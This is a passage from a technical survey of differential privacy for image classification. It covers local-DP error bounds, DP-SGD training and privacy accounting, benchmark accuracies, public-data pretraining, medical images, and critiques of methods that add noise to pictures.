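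Constant factors in the error matter at this scale. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) compares PrivUnit-type methods with a faster randomizer whose error has the same order but a larger constant. When a digit classifier was trained on MNIST with phones sending private updates at ε = 10, the faster randomizer lowered accuracy by about 10%. The paper's own method, ProjUnit, projects each phone's vector onto a random, much lower-dimensional subspace before randomizing it. This reduces communication and computing time but leaves the error about the same as PrivUnit's. Each phone uses a different subspace and drops most of its vector, so the server needs many phones to rebuild the whole. Reducing d only improves accuracy if the clinic can do without the dimensions it drops, which is the idea behind randomizing labels or short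 feature vectors.

### Pictures are not the worst case

The lower bounds hold for the hardest population of a given kind, which the proofs build from independent coordinates. Pixels in natural images are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and a few large shapes account for much of the difference between pictures.

Duchi and Rogers use an extreme example to show how much correlations between pixels could matter. Suppose every phone holds either a known pattern or its exact negative, and the clinic wants the average. Each phone then needs to send only one bit to indicate which it has. The squared error is of order d/(n·min{ε², 1}), compared with d/n without privacy, so the additional factor of d disappears. Pictures of cats and trucks lie somewhere between this case and independent pixels. Nobody had a general theory of where they lie, and Duchi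 and Rogers called the use of such correlations a major open question.

Structure can also help when the clinic does not know it in advance, provided the clinic can ask questions in stages. For an average with only one non-zero coordinate, Duchi and Rogers divide the phones into two halves. They split the first half into d groups, each of which estimates one coordinate. The clinic uses these estimates to find the non-zero coordinate, then asks the second half about that coordinate alone. With enough phones, the squared error is of order 1/(nε²), which does not depend on d. This requires far more phones than coordinates, because each of the d groups must be large enough to give a reliable estimate. With 50,000 phones and 3,072 coordinates, the first half would provide only about eight phones per group.

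Acharya, Canonne and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Interactivity in Structured Estimation*, measured how much such follow-up questions help. If the average has no special structure, they do not improve the rate. If at most s places are non-zero, they reduce the number of phones needed by a factor of up to about log(d/s). The reduction is much larger if the s places lie next to each other. With s near √d, the number of phones needed for a given accuracy then falls from about d^{3/2} to about d, apart from logarithms and the dependence on ε, which is a factor of around 55 for d = 3,072. The block result concerns a single block in a one-dimensional list, so it only suggests what might be possible for objects in photographs.

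### Learning to classify

A classifier only has to put new pictures in the right class, not reconstruct an average picture, so a noisy estimate of each pixel might be good enough. Researchers have therefore derived limits for classification itself.

*Classification under local differential privacy* (Berrett and Butucea, 2019) considers points in d dimensions with two possible labels, where the probability of each label changes smoothly from place to place. In its method, the clinic lays a grid over the space and each phone marks the grid points close to its data. A phone can mark up to 2^d points, so it adds Laplace noise of scale 2^{d+1}/ε to the value at every grid point. Half the phones mark grid points whatever their label, and the other half do so only if their label is 1. To classify a new point, the clinic compares the two halves' totals at nearby grid points.

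They prove that no locally private method can achieve a better rate for ε up to 1, even if phones see earlier reports before answering. In the simplest version of their assumptions, the excess error (how much more often the classifier is wrong than the best possible one) shrinks as

$$(n\varepsilon^2)^{-1/(2d+2)}\quad\text{with local DP, and}\quad n^{-1/(d+2)}\quad\text{without privacy.}$$

To halve the excess error in two dimensions, the clinic needs 64 times as much data with local DP and 16 times as much without it. In ten dimensions, the factors are 4.2 million and 4,096. For the 784 dimensions of MNIST, even the non-private factor has more than 230 digits. Yet ordinary networks trained on 60,000 MNIST images classify over 99% of the test digits correctly. The theorem's factors are so much larger because it covers any smooth relation between pixels and labels, including ones much more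 complicated than those in handwriting. It proves that higher dimension hurts private classifiers more than ordinary ones, but it can't be used to predict the accuracy of either on real images.

For simpler classifiers, the loss looks more like the one for averages. Logistic regression gives every pixel a weight, adds up the weighted pixels, and turns the sum into a probability. Duchi and Rogers prove that its worst-case excess loss is at least of order d²/(n·min{ε, ε²}) once n is large enough, compared with d/n without privacy. The extra factor of d therefore appears even if the clinic only wants good predictions. By this formula, bringing the loss down to 0.1 at ε = 1 would take about 6 million pictures of MNIST's size or 94 million of CIFAR-10's, up to a constant factor. The bound covers only logistic regression.

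Follow-up questions can matter much more for learning than for averaging. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed that locally private learning is closely related to learning from statistical queries, where an algorithm receives only approximate averages over the population and never sees individual records. Most such algorithms choose each question based on earlier answers. Gradient training does too, because the clinic has to know the current parameters before it can ask how to improve them.

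Without this back-and-forth, local protocols need exponentially many records to solve some otherwise easy problems. *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) proves this for learning linear separators, which divide two classes with a flat boundary. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, extend the result to classes with a wide gap, or margin, between them, which ordinary algorithms handle easily. They construct two populations whose simple averages nearly match, although a flat boundary with a wide margin almost separates them. A clinic that must choose all its questions in advance can hardly tell the two populations apart. For a margin γ, the number of records it needs grows exponentially in a power of 1/γ, provided that the dimension is large enough.

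One round is enough, however, for least-squares regression and for finding the main directions of variation in the data, because both depend only on simple averages. Dagan and Feldman also point to earlier work in which public unlabelled data made it possible to learn wide-margin classifiers efficiently in one round.

With many rounds, a locally private version of the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects its boundary after each mistake, needs a number of records that grows only polynomially in 1/γ, 1/ε and the inverse of the target error. The clinic can first project the data at random onto fewer dimensions, which keeps the classes separated, so the number of records needed no longer depends on the number of pixels. However, raw photographs may not have a wide margin, and the method takes on the order of 1/γ² rounds, or about a hundred for γ = 0.1. If each of 50,000 phones answers in only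 one round, the clinic gets about 500 reports per round. If every phone answers in every round, simple composition divides a total privacy budget of ε = 1 into 0.01 per answer.

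## Training an image classifier with central noise

A central trainer also needs thousands of gradient steps, all within one privacy budget. This is feasible because the trainer holds the raw photographs, so it can add noise just once per step, to a sum over thousands of images. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) set out the standard method, DP-SGD, in the form researchers still use.

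### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose the clinic has 50,000 photographs and a network with one million parameters. It chooses a batch size of B = 4,096, a clipping length of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 3. One step then goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch. Each photograph enters it independently with probability q = 4,096/50,000, or 8.2%, so the actual size varies around 4,096.
2. For every photograph in the batch, the trainer computes a separate gradient g_i. Ordinary training needs only the average.
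3. It clips each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g_i‖). A gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one photograph changes this sum by a length of at most C, which is therefore the sensitivity.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each of the million entries of the sum.
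6. It divides by B and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

With w for the parameters, γ for the step size, p for the number of parameters and ξ for a vector of p independent standard normal values, the update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\gamma}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)g_i+\sigma C\,\xi\right).$$

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) points out that the original method divides by the expected batch size. The actual size would depend on whether a particular photograph was in the batch.

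Each entry of the averaged gradient gets noise of 3/4,096, or 0.00073. Over a million entries, the length of the noise is

$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt p}{B}=\frac{3\cdot 1\cdot 1{,}000}{4{,}096}\approx 0.73 .$$

The averaged gradient has a length of at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if every photograph's gradient points in the same direction. If each participant added this noise to its own gradient, the noise in the average would be 64 times as long, or about 47.

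A network can still learn with noise of length 0.73 because the noise points in a random direction, and its component along the true gradient is typically only 0.00073. Over 2,500 steps, independent noise adds up to √2,500 = 50 times its single-step length, while a gradient that kept pointing the same way would add up to 2,500 times its single-step length.

*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) explains that clipping makes the average gradient a biased estimate of the true gradient, because images with large gradients lose part of their influence. Lowering the clipping limit reduces the noise but distorts the average more.

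Clipping also rules out batch normalization, a common network component that rescales the values computed from one image using statistics of the whole batch. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that batch normalization makes it impossible to bound the effect of a single image. Most private networks instead use group normalization, which rescales each image's values using only that image's statistics.

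### Accounting for thousands of steps

Random batches reduce the privacy budget each step uses, because a photograph can't affect a step it takes no part in, and an attacker doesn't know which steps those are. If a step would have a budget of ε when every photograph is used, including each photograph with probability q reduces it to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). For ε = 1 and q = 8.2%, that is 0.13. Under simple composition, 2,500 such steps would still give a total of about 330.

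To get a tighter total, the trainer uses a privacy accountant, a program that tracks more than one number per step. A common choice is the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where P and Q are the distributions of the output with and without one record. It adds up over steps. If one step has a divergence of at most g_α, then S steps satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

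$$\varepsilon=\min_{\alpha}\left\{S\,g_\alpha+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\right\}.$$

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found that g_α is close to αq²/(2σ²) when σ is above about 2. Putting this into the formula and choosing the best α gives an approximation that fits on one line:

$$\varepsilon\approx\eta^2+2\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad \eta^2=\frac{q^2S}{2\sigma^2}.$$

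With the clinic's settings (2,500 steps and δ = 0.00001), η² is 0.93 and ε is about 7.5. If every step used all 50,000 photographs with the same σ, ε would be about 219.

That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sampling. A trainer that used every photograph would divide the noise by 50,000 instead of 4,096, so it could raise σ to about 37 and still have the same noise in the averaged gradient and the same ε of 7.5. The real benefit of sampling is that the trainer computes only a twelfth as many gradients for the same privacy and noise.

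Extra data helps more under central DP than under local DP. By the formula, doubling the number of photographs while keeping the same batch size halves q and η and lowers ε from 7.5 to about 3.5. Sander and colleagues observed this in their experiments, and accuracy also improved.

Several conventions make published values of ε lower than they would otherwise be. Sander and colleagues compare datasets that differ by one added or removed image, so an ε of 7.5 corresponds to roughly 15 under local DP's definition, which replaces one image with another. De and colleagues, like many others, tried many settings on the private images without counting those trials toward ε.

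Most software also shuffles the images and works through them in fixed batches, but reports ε as if it had drawn each batch independently. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, and Ertan and van Dijk (2026) describe the mismatch as persistent in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They also prove that in one pass through M shuffled batches, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or an attacker who sees every update can detect a record considerably better than by guessing. The clinic's σ of 3 is well above the threshold for its 12 batches, which is about 0.45.

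### Why larger batches help

For a fixed ε and number of steps, the approximation above gives the same ratio σ/B, and so the same noise in the averaged gradient, for any batch size. A smaller batch needs a smaller σ to keep that ratio, but below σ = 2 the approximation fails and the true ε rises steeply. With 128 photographs per batch, the clinic would need σ = 0.09 to have the same noise as before, and the privacy guarantee would be worthless.

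Sander and colleagues varied the batch size B while holding σ/B and the number of training steps constant. As batches grew, accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on ImageNet. Larger batches therefore help by improving the privacy guarantee for a given amount of noise. The best published methods mostly use σ between 2 and 4, and Sander and colleagues argue that researchers found this range by trial and error.

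Google Research's 2022 post *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* reports that raising the batch size from 1,024 to 65,536, with 64 times as many passes through the data, cut ε from 980 million to 67,000 while accuracy stayed at about 57%. Both values of ε are too large to offer any protection.

Training with central noise takes more computing time than ordinary training. According to Sander and colleagues, reproducing De and colleagues' private ImageNet result took four days on 32 processors, while ordinary training takes a few hours on the same hardware.

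### The dimension of the network

Under central DP, the length of the noise grows with √p, where p is the number of parameters, not pixels. In the clinic's example, a network with ten million parameters would have noise of length 2.3, more than twice the longest possible gradient. Several research groups concluded that large networks were unsuitable for private training, and designed small ones or trained only part of a network.

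De and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic. Their best CIFAR-10 result without public data came from a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a standard type of network. The total length of the noise doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does, because its component along any one useful direction doesn't grow when the network gets more parameters. The number of parameters still matters in practice, and some of the best results with public data come from training only a few thousand of them.

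### Accuracy without public data

Early results were good only on easy images. In a comparison in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026), the method of Abadi and colleagues correctly classifies 95.0% of MNIST digits at ε = 2, compared with 98.3% for the same simple network without privacy.

In 2021, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using hand-designed features instead of learned ones. They passed the images through a ScatterNet, a set of fixed mathematical filters, and trained only a small network on its output. A year later, Helena Klause and co-authors reached 71.7% accuracy with a conventional network, but at a much larger ε.

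De and colleagues then raised the record to 81.4% by combining several techniques. They used large batches and group normalization, standardized the network's weights, and averaged the parameters over many steps. They also computed gradients for several altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and averaged these before clipping, so the extra copies did not weaken the privacy guarantee. Together, the techniques raised accuracy on held-out images from 50.8% to 79.7%. Klause and co-authors adopted them soon afterwards and reached 82.5%.

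On ImageNet, Alexey Kurakin and co-authors reached only 6.2% accuracy in 2022. De and colleagues later reached 32.4%, and Sander and colleagues reached 39.2% after searching for good settings with small batches, which need less compute. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) came close with a method that updates only the parameters with the largest noisy gradients at each step.

The last column of the table gives the usual accuracy of an ordinary network on the same images: a simple network for MNIST, a 40-layer Wide-ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

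| Work | Images | Network | ε | δ | Accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | MNIST | simple network | 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | small network on ScatterNet features | 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 69.3% | above 95% |
| De and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 56.8% | above 95% |
| De and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet, 40 layers | 8 | 10⁻⁵ | 81.4% | above 95% |
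| Hudişteanu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet, 16 layers | 8 | 10⁻⁵ | 71.4% | above 95% |
| De and colleagues | ImageNet | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 32.4% | about 76% |
| Sander and colleagues | ImageNet | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 39.2% | about 76% |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues | ImageNet | Wide-ResNet, 16 layers | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.1% | about 76% |

Private training from scratch lowers accuracy by over 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about half on ImageNet, even with a trusted party and a large privacy budget. At ε = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by nearly 40 points.

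Newer optimizers have not clearly changed this. Hudişteanu and colleagues beat DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 points at ε = 8, but their DP-SGD baseline reached only 71.0%, ten points below the result from De and colleagues. *SMA-DP* (2026) compares several private optimizers that adapt their step sizes during training, and most reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Mokhtari and colleagues have opened a public leaderboard for private image classification. Its top entries without public data are still De and colleagues' accuracies of 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and 32.4% on ImageNet. It omits higher results from Klause and colleagues (82.5% on CIFAR-10) and Sander and colleagues (39.2% on ImageNet), so it no longer reliably shows the best results.

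DermaMNIST, a collection of small pictures of skin lesions with 7,007 training images, is the closest test to the clinic's moles. Rao and colleagues quote accuracies for DP-SGD of 68.3% at ε = 1 and 72.6% at ε = 7.42, compared with 76.2% without privacy. About two-thirds of the pictures show ordinary moles, so a program that always gave that answer would score about 67%, only about one point below DP-SGD at ε = 1.

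### A result that doesn't fit the table

Rao and colleagues report much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their own method, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. The same network reaches 92.35% without privacy. Their method protects only the images and treats the labels as public. They acknowledge that DP-SGD offers strictly stronger protection because it covers both, so the accuracy figures for the two methods aren't comparable.

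The privacy proof also has a gap. For each training image, the network produces ten class probabilities. The trainer replaces them with a random list of probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution that depends on the original list, and computes the error from the random list and the true label. The proof bounds how much the random lists reveal about the images. It then treats the rest of the training step as post-processing, which can't weaken privacy.

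But the rest of the step uses the raw image again. The trainer computes the gradient by working backwards from the error through the network, using the values that the image produced in every layer. In a network whose first layer connects to all the pixels, an image's contribution to that layer's gradient consists of multiples of the image. The algorithm does not clip these gradients or add noise to them.

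Another theorem by Rao and colleagues makes the problem clearer. For a single image, the gradient with respect to the network's raw output scores, averaged over the random lists, is the ordinary non-private gradient multiplied by a positive number. Their networks also use batch normalization, which lets each image affect the gradients of the others. The accuracy figures may well be correct, but the proof doesn't establish the values of ε reported with them.

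### Adding public images

Private training works much better when the network has already learned from public images. The trainer first trains the network on public data without noise, then fine-tunes it on the private images with DP-SGD. When De and colleagues treated ImageNet as public, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.8% to 94.7% at ε = 1 and from 81.4% to 96.7% at ε = 8.

With ImageNet as the private collection, they pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's very large image collection. Accuracy was 84.4% at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8, with δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 88.5% for the same network fine-tuned without privacy. Hudişteanu and colleagues found a similarly small loss on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, where accuracy was 97.1% with privacy and 98.5% without. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same type of network lost more, reaching 83.6% with privacy and 90.5% without.

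Part of the reason is that the network has less left to learn from the private images. A network that already recognizes edges, textures and objects can turn each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and private training may only have to fit a single layer that maps embeddings to classes. For embeddings of 768 numbers and ten classes, that layer has 7,690 parameters. With that few parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient in the clinic's example would have a length of 0.06 instead of 0.73.

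Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, train a classifier without private gradients. They use CLIP, a public network trained on pictures and captions from the internet, to convert each private image into 768 numbers, called an embedding. They group the embeddings of each class into clusters with a differentially private method, and add noise to their estimates of each cluster's centre and spread. They then draw artificial embeddings from these clusters and train a small network on them in the ordinary way.

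With δ = 0.00001, this method reaches 96.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 97.0% at ε = 8. The clinic could train any number of classifiers on the artificial embeddings without using more of the privacy budget. Turning the embeddings back into pictures lowers accuracy, and a classifier trained on 50,000 artificial images reaches 90.6% at ε = 8. On CAMELYON17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer metastases, the embedding method reaches 93.1% at ε = 10, close to the best non-private result of 95.7%.

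High accuracy with public data may be weak evidence of how well private learning works. On Mokhtari and colleagues' leaderboard, a network trained on none of the private ImageNet images, and so with ε = 0, classifies 80.1% of the test images correctly. De and colleagues' network reaches 84.4% at ε = 1, only about four points higher, although the two networks differ in other ways too. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results at ε = 0 alongside those from private training, and comparing methods only when they use the same public data.

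### Chest X-rays and retinas

CIFAR-10 also resembles the public images that researchers use for pretraining, while many medical images do not. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore tested private training on two medical collections. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays labeled for five conditions, and EyePACS has 35,126 retinal photographs for training, graded by the severity of diabetic eye disease.

They measured performance by AUC, which for a yes-or-no question is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows some of their results, with δ = 10⁻⁶ for the X-rays and 10⁻⁵ for the retinas.

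| Images | Network | Public data | AUC at ε = 1 | AUC at ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | small network on ScatterNet features | none | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Chest X-rays | Wide-ResNet | none | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Chest X-rays | Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Retinas | small network on ScatterNet features | none | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
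| Retinas | Wide-ResNet | none | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Retinas | Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pretraining on ImageNet helped a lot with the retinal images but only modestly with the X-rays. A large CLIP-type network that does very well on CIFAR-10 without training on it scored 59.1% on the X-rays and 50.7% on the retinal images, which is close to chance.

Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. Their strongest evidence is that De and colleagues' techniques gave mixed results. Training on several altered copies of each image mostly helped with X-rays but not with retinas, and averaging the parameters helped only occasionally. Larger batches improved 80% of the X-ray experiments but lowered the AUC in most of the retina experiments. The batch-size comparison somewhat disadvantaged large batches because they fixed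 the number of passes through the data, so a batch four times as large meant a quarter as many steps. When they allowed more passes in one retina experiment, larger batches helped.

Privacy noise also explains only part of the low scores. The best non-private AUC the paper cites for the retinal images is 95.1%, compared with 83.6% for its own non-private network. On the X-rays, a stronger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 93.7% for the best non-private result.

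The privacy guarantee covers one image, but the X-rays come from 64,540 patients, with about 3.5 images each on average. At ε = 1 per image, the average patient therefore has a weaker guarantee, of about ε = 3.5.

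## Adding noise to the images before collection

In the simplest approach under local DP, each phone adds noise to its photograph before sending it. The clinic can then train any network on the noisy pictures. But with ε near 1, a whole-image guarantee for a CIFAR-10 picture requires adding Laplace noise of about 4,300 times the full brightness range to every value.

Most published methods add far less noise than this because they protect a smaller unit. Their ε covers one pixel, a few pixels, or one number computed from the picture.

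### Pixelization

Fan, in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, combined noise with pixelization, the mosaic effect that television uses to hide faces. The method, from 2018, divides a grey image into square cells of b by b pixels, replaces each cell with its average brightness, and adds Laplace noise to the averages. The guarantee covers any two images that differ in at most m pixels. Changing m pixels by the full 255 levels moves the averages by at most 255m/b² in total, so the published value of cell k is

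$$\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{(x,y)\in\text{cell }k} I(x,y)+Z_k,\qquad Z_k\sim\mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{255\,m}{b^2\varepsilon}\right),$$

where I(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel. With Fan's default settings of b = 16, m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 32 grey levels. Adding noise to every pixel separately would take a scale of 8,160 for the same guarantee.

The user chooses m to match the object that needs protection. In Fan's examples, a pedestrian in a street scene covers about 360 pixels, and the area around the eyes in a portrait about 120. The default of 16 is much smaller than either. Because the noise stays the same, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of changed pixels, and ε = 0.5 for 16 pixels becomes 3.75 for the eyes and 11.25 for the pedestrian. For a whole image of d pixels, it becomes about

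$$\varepsilon_{\text{image}}=\frac{d}{m}\,\varepsilon .$$

Fan trained neural networks on noisy pictures with their true labels, then tested them on other noisy pictures. The experiment simulated an attacker trying to identify digits or people, so Fan counted low accuracy as a success. A clinic training on noisy photographs would follow the same procedure but want high accuracy. The table shows the accuracies for m = 16 and b = 16. Fan took its figures for pixelization without noise from an earlier study.

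| Images | Random guess | Pixelized, no noise | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10% | 52.1% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 21.5% | 23.0% |
| Faces of 40 people | 2.5% | 96.3% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, averaging causes much of the accuracy loss. Cells of this size reduce each digit image to four numbers, which lowers accuracy from over 99% to 52% even without noise. The face images are larger and keep 42 cells, which is enough to identify most people, so nearly all of their accuracy loss comes from the noise.

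Smaller cells keep more detail but need more noise. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, Reilly and Fan tested cells of 6 by 6 pixels on photographs of eyes. Eye-tracking software confidently found the pupil in 47% of the images at ε = 0.1 and in 46% at ε = 10. Reducing the noise did not help because the averaging had already removed the detail the software needed.

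*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, 2025) uses small cells for people and large ones for the background. This preserves human outlines better, but the pattern of cell sizes, which the noise does not hide, also shows where the people are.

### Noise on frequencies and eigenfaces

Instead of listing pixels, a device can describe a picture by its coarse and fine patterns and add noise to those. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain*, do this in a method known as DCTDP:

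1. The device enlarges a 112 by 112 face eightfold and splits it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so each block roughly corresponds to one original pixel.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, the calculation behind JPEG files. This turns each block into 64 coefficients per colour channel, ranging from the block's average to its finest detail.
3. It drops the average, which matters a lot to human viewers but little to the network.
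4. It adds Laplace noise to the other 63 coefficients. During training, the system learns how to divide a fixed total budget among them with the least harm to recognition.

On LFW, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy is 99.5% with an average ε of 0.5 per coefficient and 99.6% without noise. Ji and colleagues also added noise to whole training collections at an average ε of 2, and networks trained on the noisy images did almost as well as networks trained on the originals.

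Each face has 112 × 112 × 189 = 2,370,816 coefficients, so even a small average budget adds up to a very large total. By Ji and colleagues' own lemma, the ε for the whole face is the sum of the coefficients' budgets, or about 1.19 million.

The number of coefficients also distorts one of their comparisons. When they added noise directly to the colour values, again with an average ε of 0.5, accuracy on LFW fell to 84.8%, which they present as evidence for working with frequencies. But a 112 by 112 colour image has only 37,632 values, so the frequency version had 63 times the total privacy budget.

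*Privacy Preserving Face Recognition Utilizing Differential Privacy* (Chamikara, Bertok and colleagues, 2020) presents PEEP, a method that reduces the number of values before adding noise. PEEP describes each face as an average face plus a weighted mixture of standard patterns, called eigenfaces. It scales each weight to between 0 and 1 and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. On 1,140 photographs of five politicians, accuracy falls from 85% without noise to 79% at ε = 8. Almost half the photographs show George W. Bush, so a program that always named him would score about 46%.

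That amount of noise is correct for a single weight, but several of their tests use 128 weights per face, so ε = 8 per weight adds up to ε = 1,024 per face. Chamikara and colleagues acknowledge that two faces can differ by more than 1 in total, but they set the sensitivity to 1 because a much larger value could drastically reduce accuracy. To guarantee ε = 8 for the whole face, the Laplace mechanism needs a sensitivity of 128, and the device would have to add noise with a scale of 16 times each weight's full range. PEEP also derives the eigenfaces from raw photographs without noise, on a computer that the owners have to trust.

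PEEP does much worse on harder tests. Ji and colleagues ran it at ε = 5 on IJB-C, a large face collection, with a threshold that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people. PEEP recognized 6% of the true pairs, compared with 91% for DCTDP and 93% for a network without noise.

Reilly and Fan also tested DP-SVD, which breaks an image into simple patterns and adds noise to the weights of the strongest ones. The patterns come from the same private image, but the method adds no noise to them. A network trained to identify the 40 people in Fan's face collection succeeded 3% of the time at ε = 0.05, hardly better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 58% at ε = 0.1, but only to 60% at ε = 10.

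### LDP-Slicing

Cao, Li and He (2026), in *LDP-Slicing*, make the most ambitious claim for randomizing pictures directly. They argue that the usual loss of accuracy "is not inherent to LDP" and results from representing the picture in an unsuitable way. Their method randomizes the individual bits of each pixel:

1. The device separates the picture into a brightness channel and two colour channels.
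2. It applies a Haar wavelet transform, which splits each channel into a coarse picture and fine details, and deletes the coarse picture. This subtracts from every pixel the average of its 2 by 2 block. People can then hardly recognize the image, but networks can still use the edges and textures. Cao and colleagues call this step pruning.
3. It writes each value as eight bits, which gives 24 bits per pixel. All the bits in the same position form a bit-plane, a black-and-white picture of the whole image.
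4. It applies binary randomized response to every bit, with a larger budget for more important bits.
5. It puts the bits back together into an ordinary image file.

To divide the budget, Cao and colleagues give each bit a weight W. The weight doubles from each bit to the next more significant one, and brightness bits have four times the weight of colour bits. They then minimize the sum of W/ε over all 24 bits, for a fixed total ε per pixel. The solution gives each bit a share proportional to the square root of its weight:

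$$\varepsilon_{\text{bit}}=\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\sqrt{W_{\text{bit}}}}{\sum_{\text{all 24 bits}}\sqrt{W}} .$$

Brightness gets half the privacy budget. At ε = 20, the highest brightness bit gets about 3.1 of that budget and is still correct 96% of the time after noise is added, while the lowest gets 0.28 and is correct 57% of the time.

Cao and colleagues trained a face recognition network on the randomized pictures, starting from a pretrained network. The next table shows how often the trained network correctly decided whether two photographs show the same person. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. AgeDB-30 is harder than LFW because it compares photographs of people at different ages.

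| ε per pixel | AgeDB-30 | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.95% | 52.88% |
| 2.4 | 54.12% | 53.62% |
| 5.2 | 68.89% | 89.31% |
| 12 | 93.70% | 99.30% |
| 20 | 96.68% | 99.75% |
| 58 | 97.45% | 99.77% |
| no noise | 97.88% | 99.77% |

Dividing the budget among bits by importance clearly improves accuracy. With equal budgets for all bits at ε = 20, accuracy on AgeDB-30 is 89.82%. Pruning lowers accuracy only slightly, since without it accuracy would be 96.90%. The method takes 5.5 milliseconds per face on a consumer computer and produces a file of normal size, while DCTDP's output takes up 63 times as much space.

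On chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, accuracy is 76.6% at ε = 1 and 90.5% at ε = 5.2. Cao and colleagues report accuracies of 80.36% on CIFAR-10 and 53.55% on CIFAR-100. They do not state the budget beside these figures, but it is probably ε = 20, because the face accuracies in the same table match those for ε = 20.

### Is the loss inherent to local DP?

The ε in LDP-Slicing covers one pixel, so by composition the whole image has a privacy budget of ε times the number of pixels. At ε = 20, that is 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12,544 × 20 = 250,880 for a 112 × 112 face image.

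By the same arithmetic, a whole-image guarantee of ε = 8 would give each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture a budget of 0.0078. The top brightness bit, which gets the largest share of that budget, would be correct 50.03% of the time. Changing the representation does not remove this problem, because one budget still has to cover the whole picture.

The good results at ε = 20 are also consistent with the theory. Duchi and Rogers's limit allows the loss to vanish once the whole-image ε is about as large as the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the whole-image ε here is 20,480.

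Cao and colleagues argue that bits are a better representation because randomized response on 256 brightness levels gives almost pure noise. This is true for small budgets, where bits do help. At ε = 1 per pixel, their method reports the top brightness bit correctly 53.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for randomized response on levels with the same share of the budget. But face recognition at ε = 1 is still hardly better than guessing.

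At ε = 20 the argument no longer holds. Brightness then has a budget of 10, and randomized response on levels would report the exact level 98.9% of the time. Randomizing each bit separately would report all eight bits correctly only about 8% of the time. The older method would therefore preserve brightness much better at the budget that Cao and colleagues use for their main results, but they did not include it in their comparisons.

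### Pruning and the per-pixel guarantee

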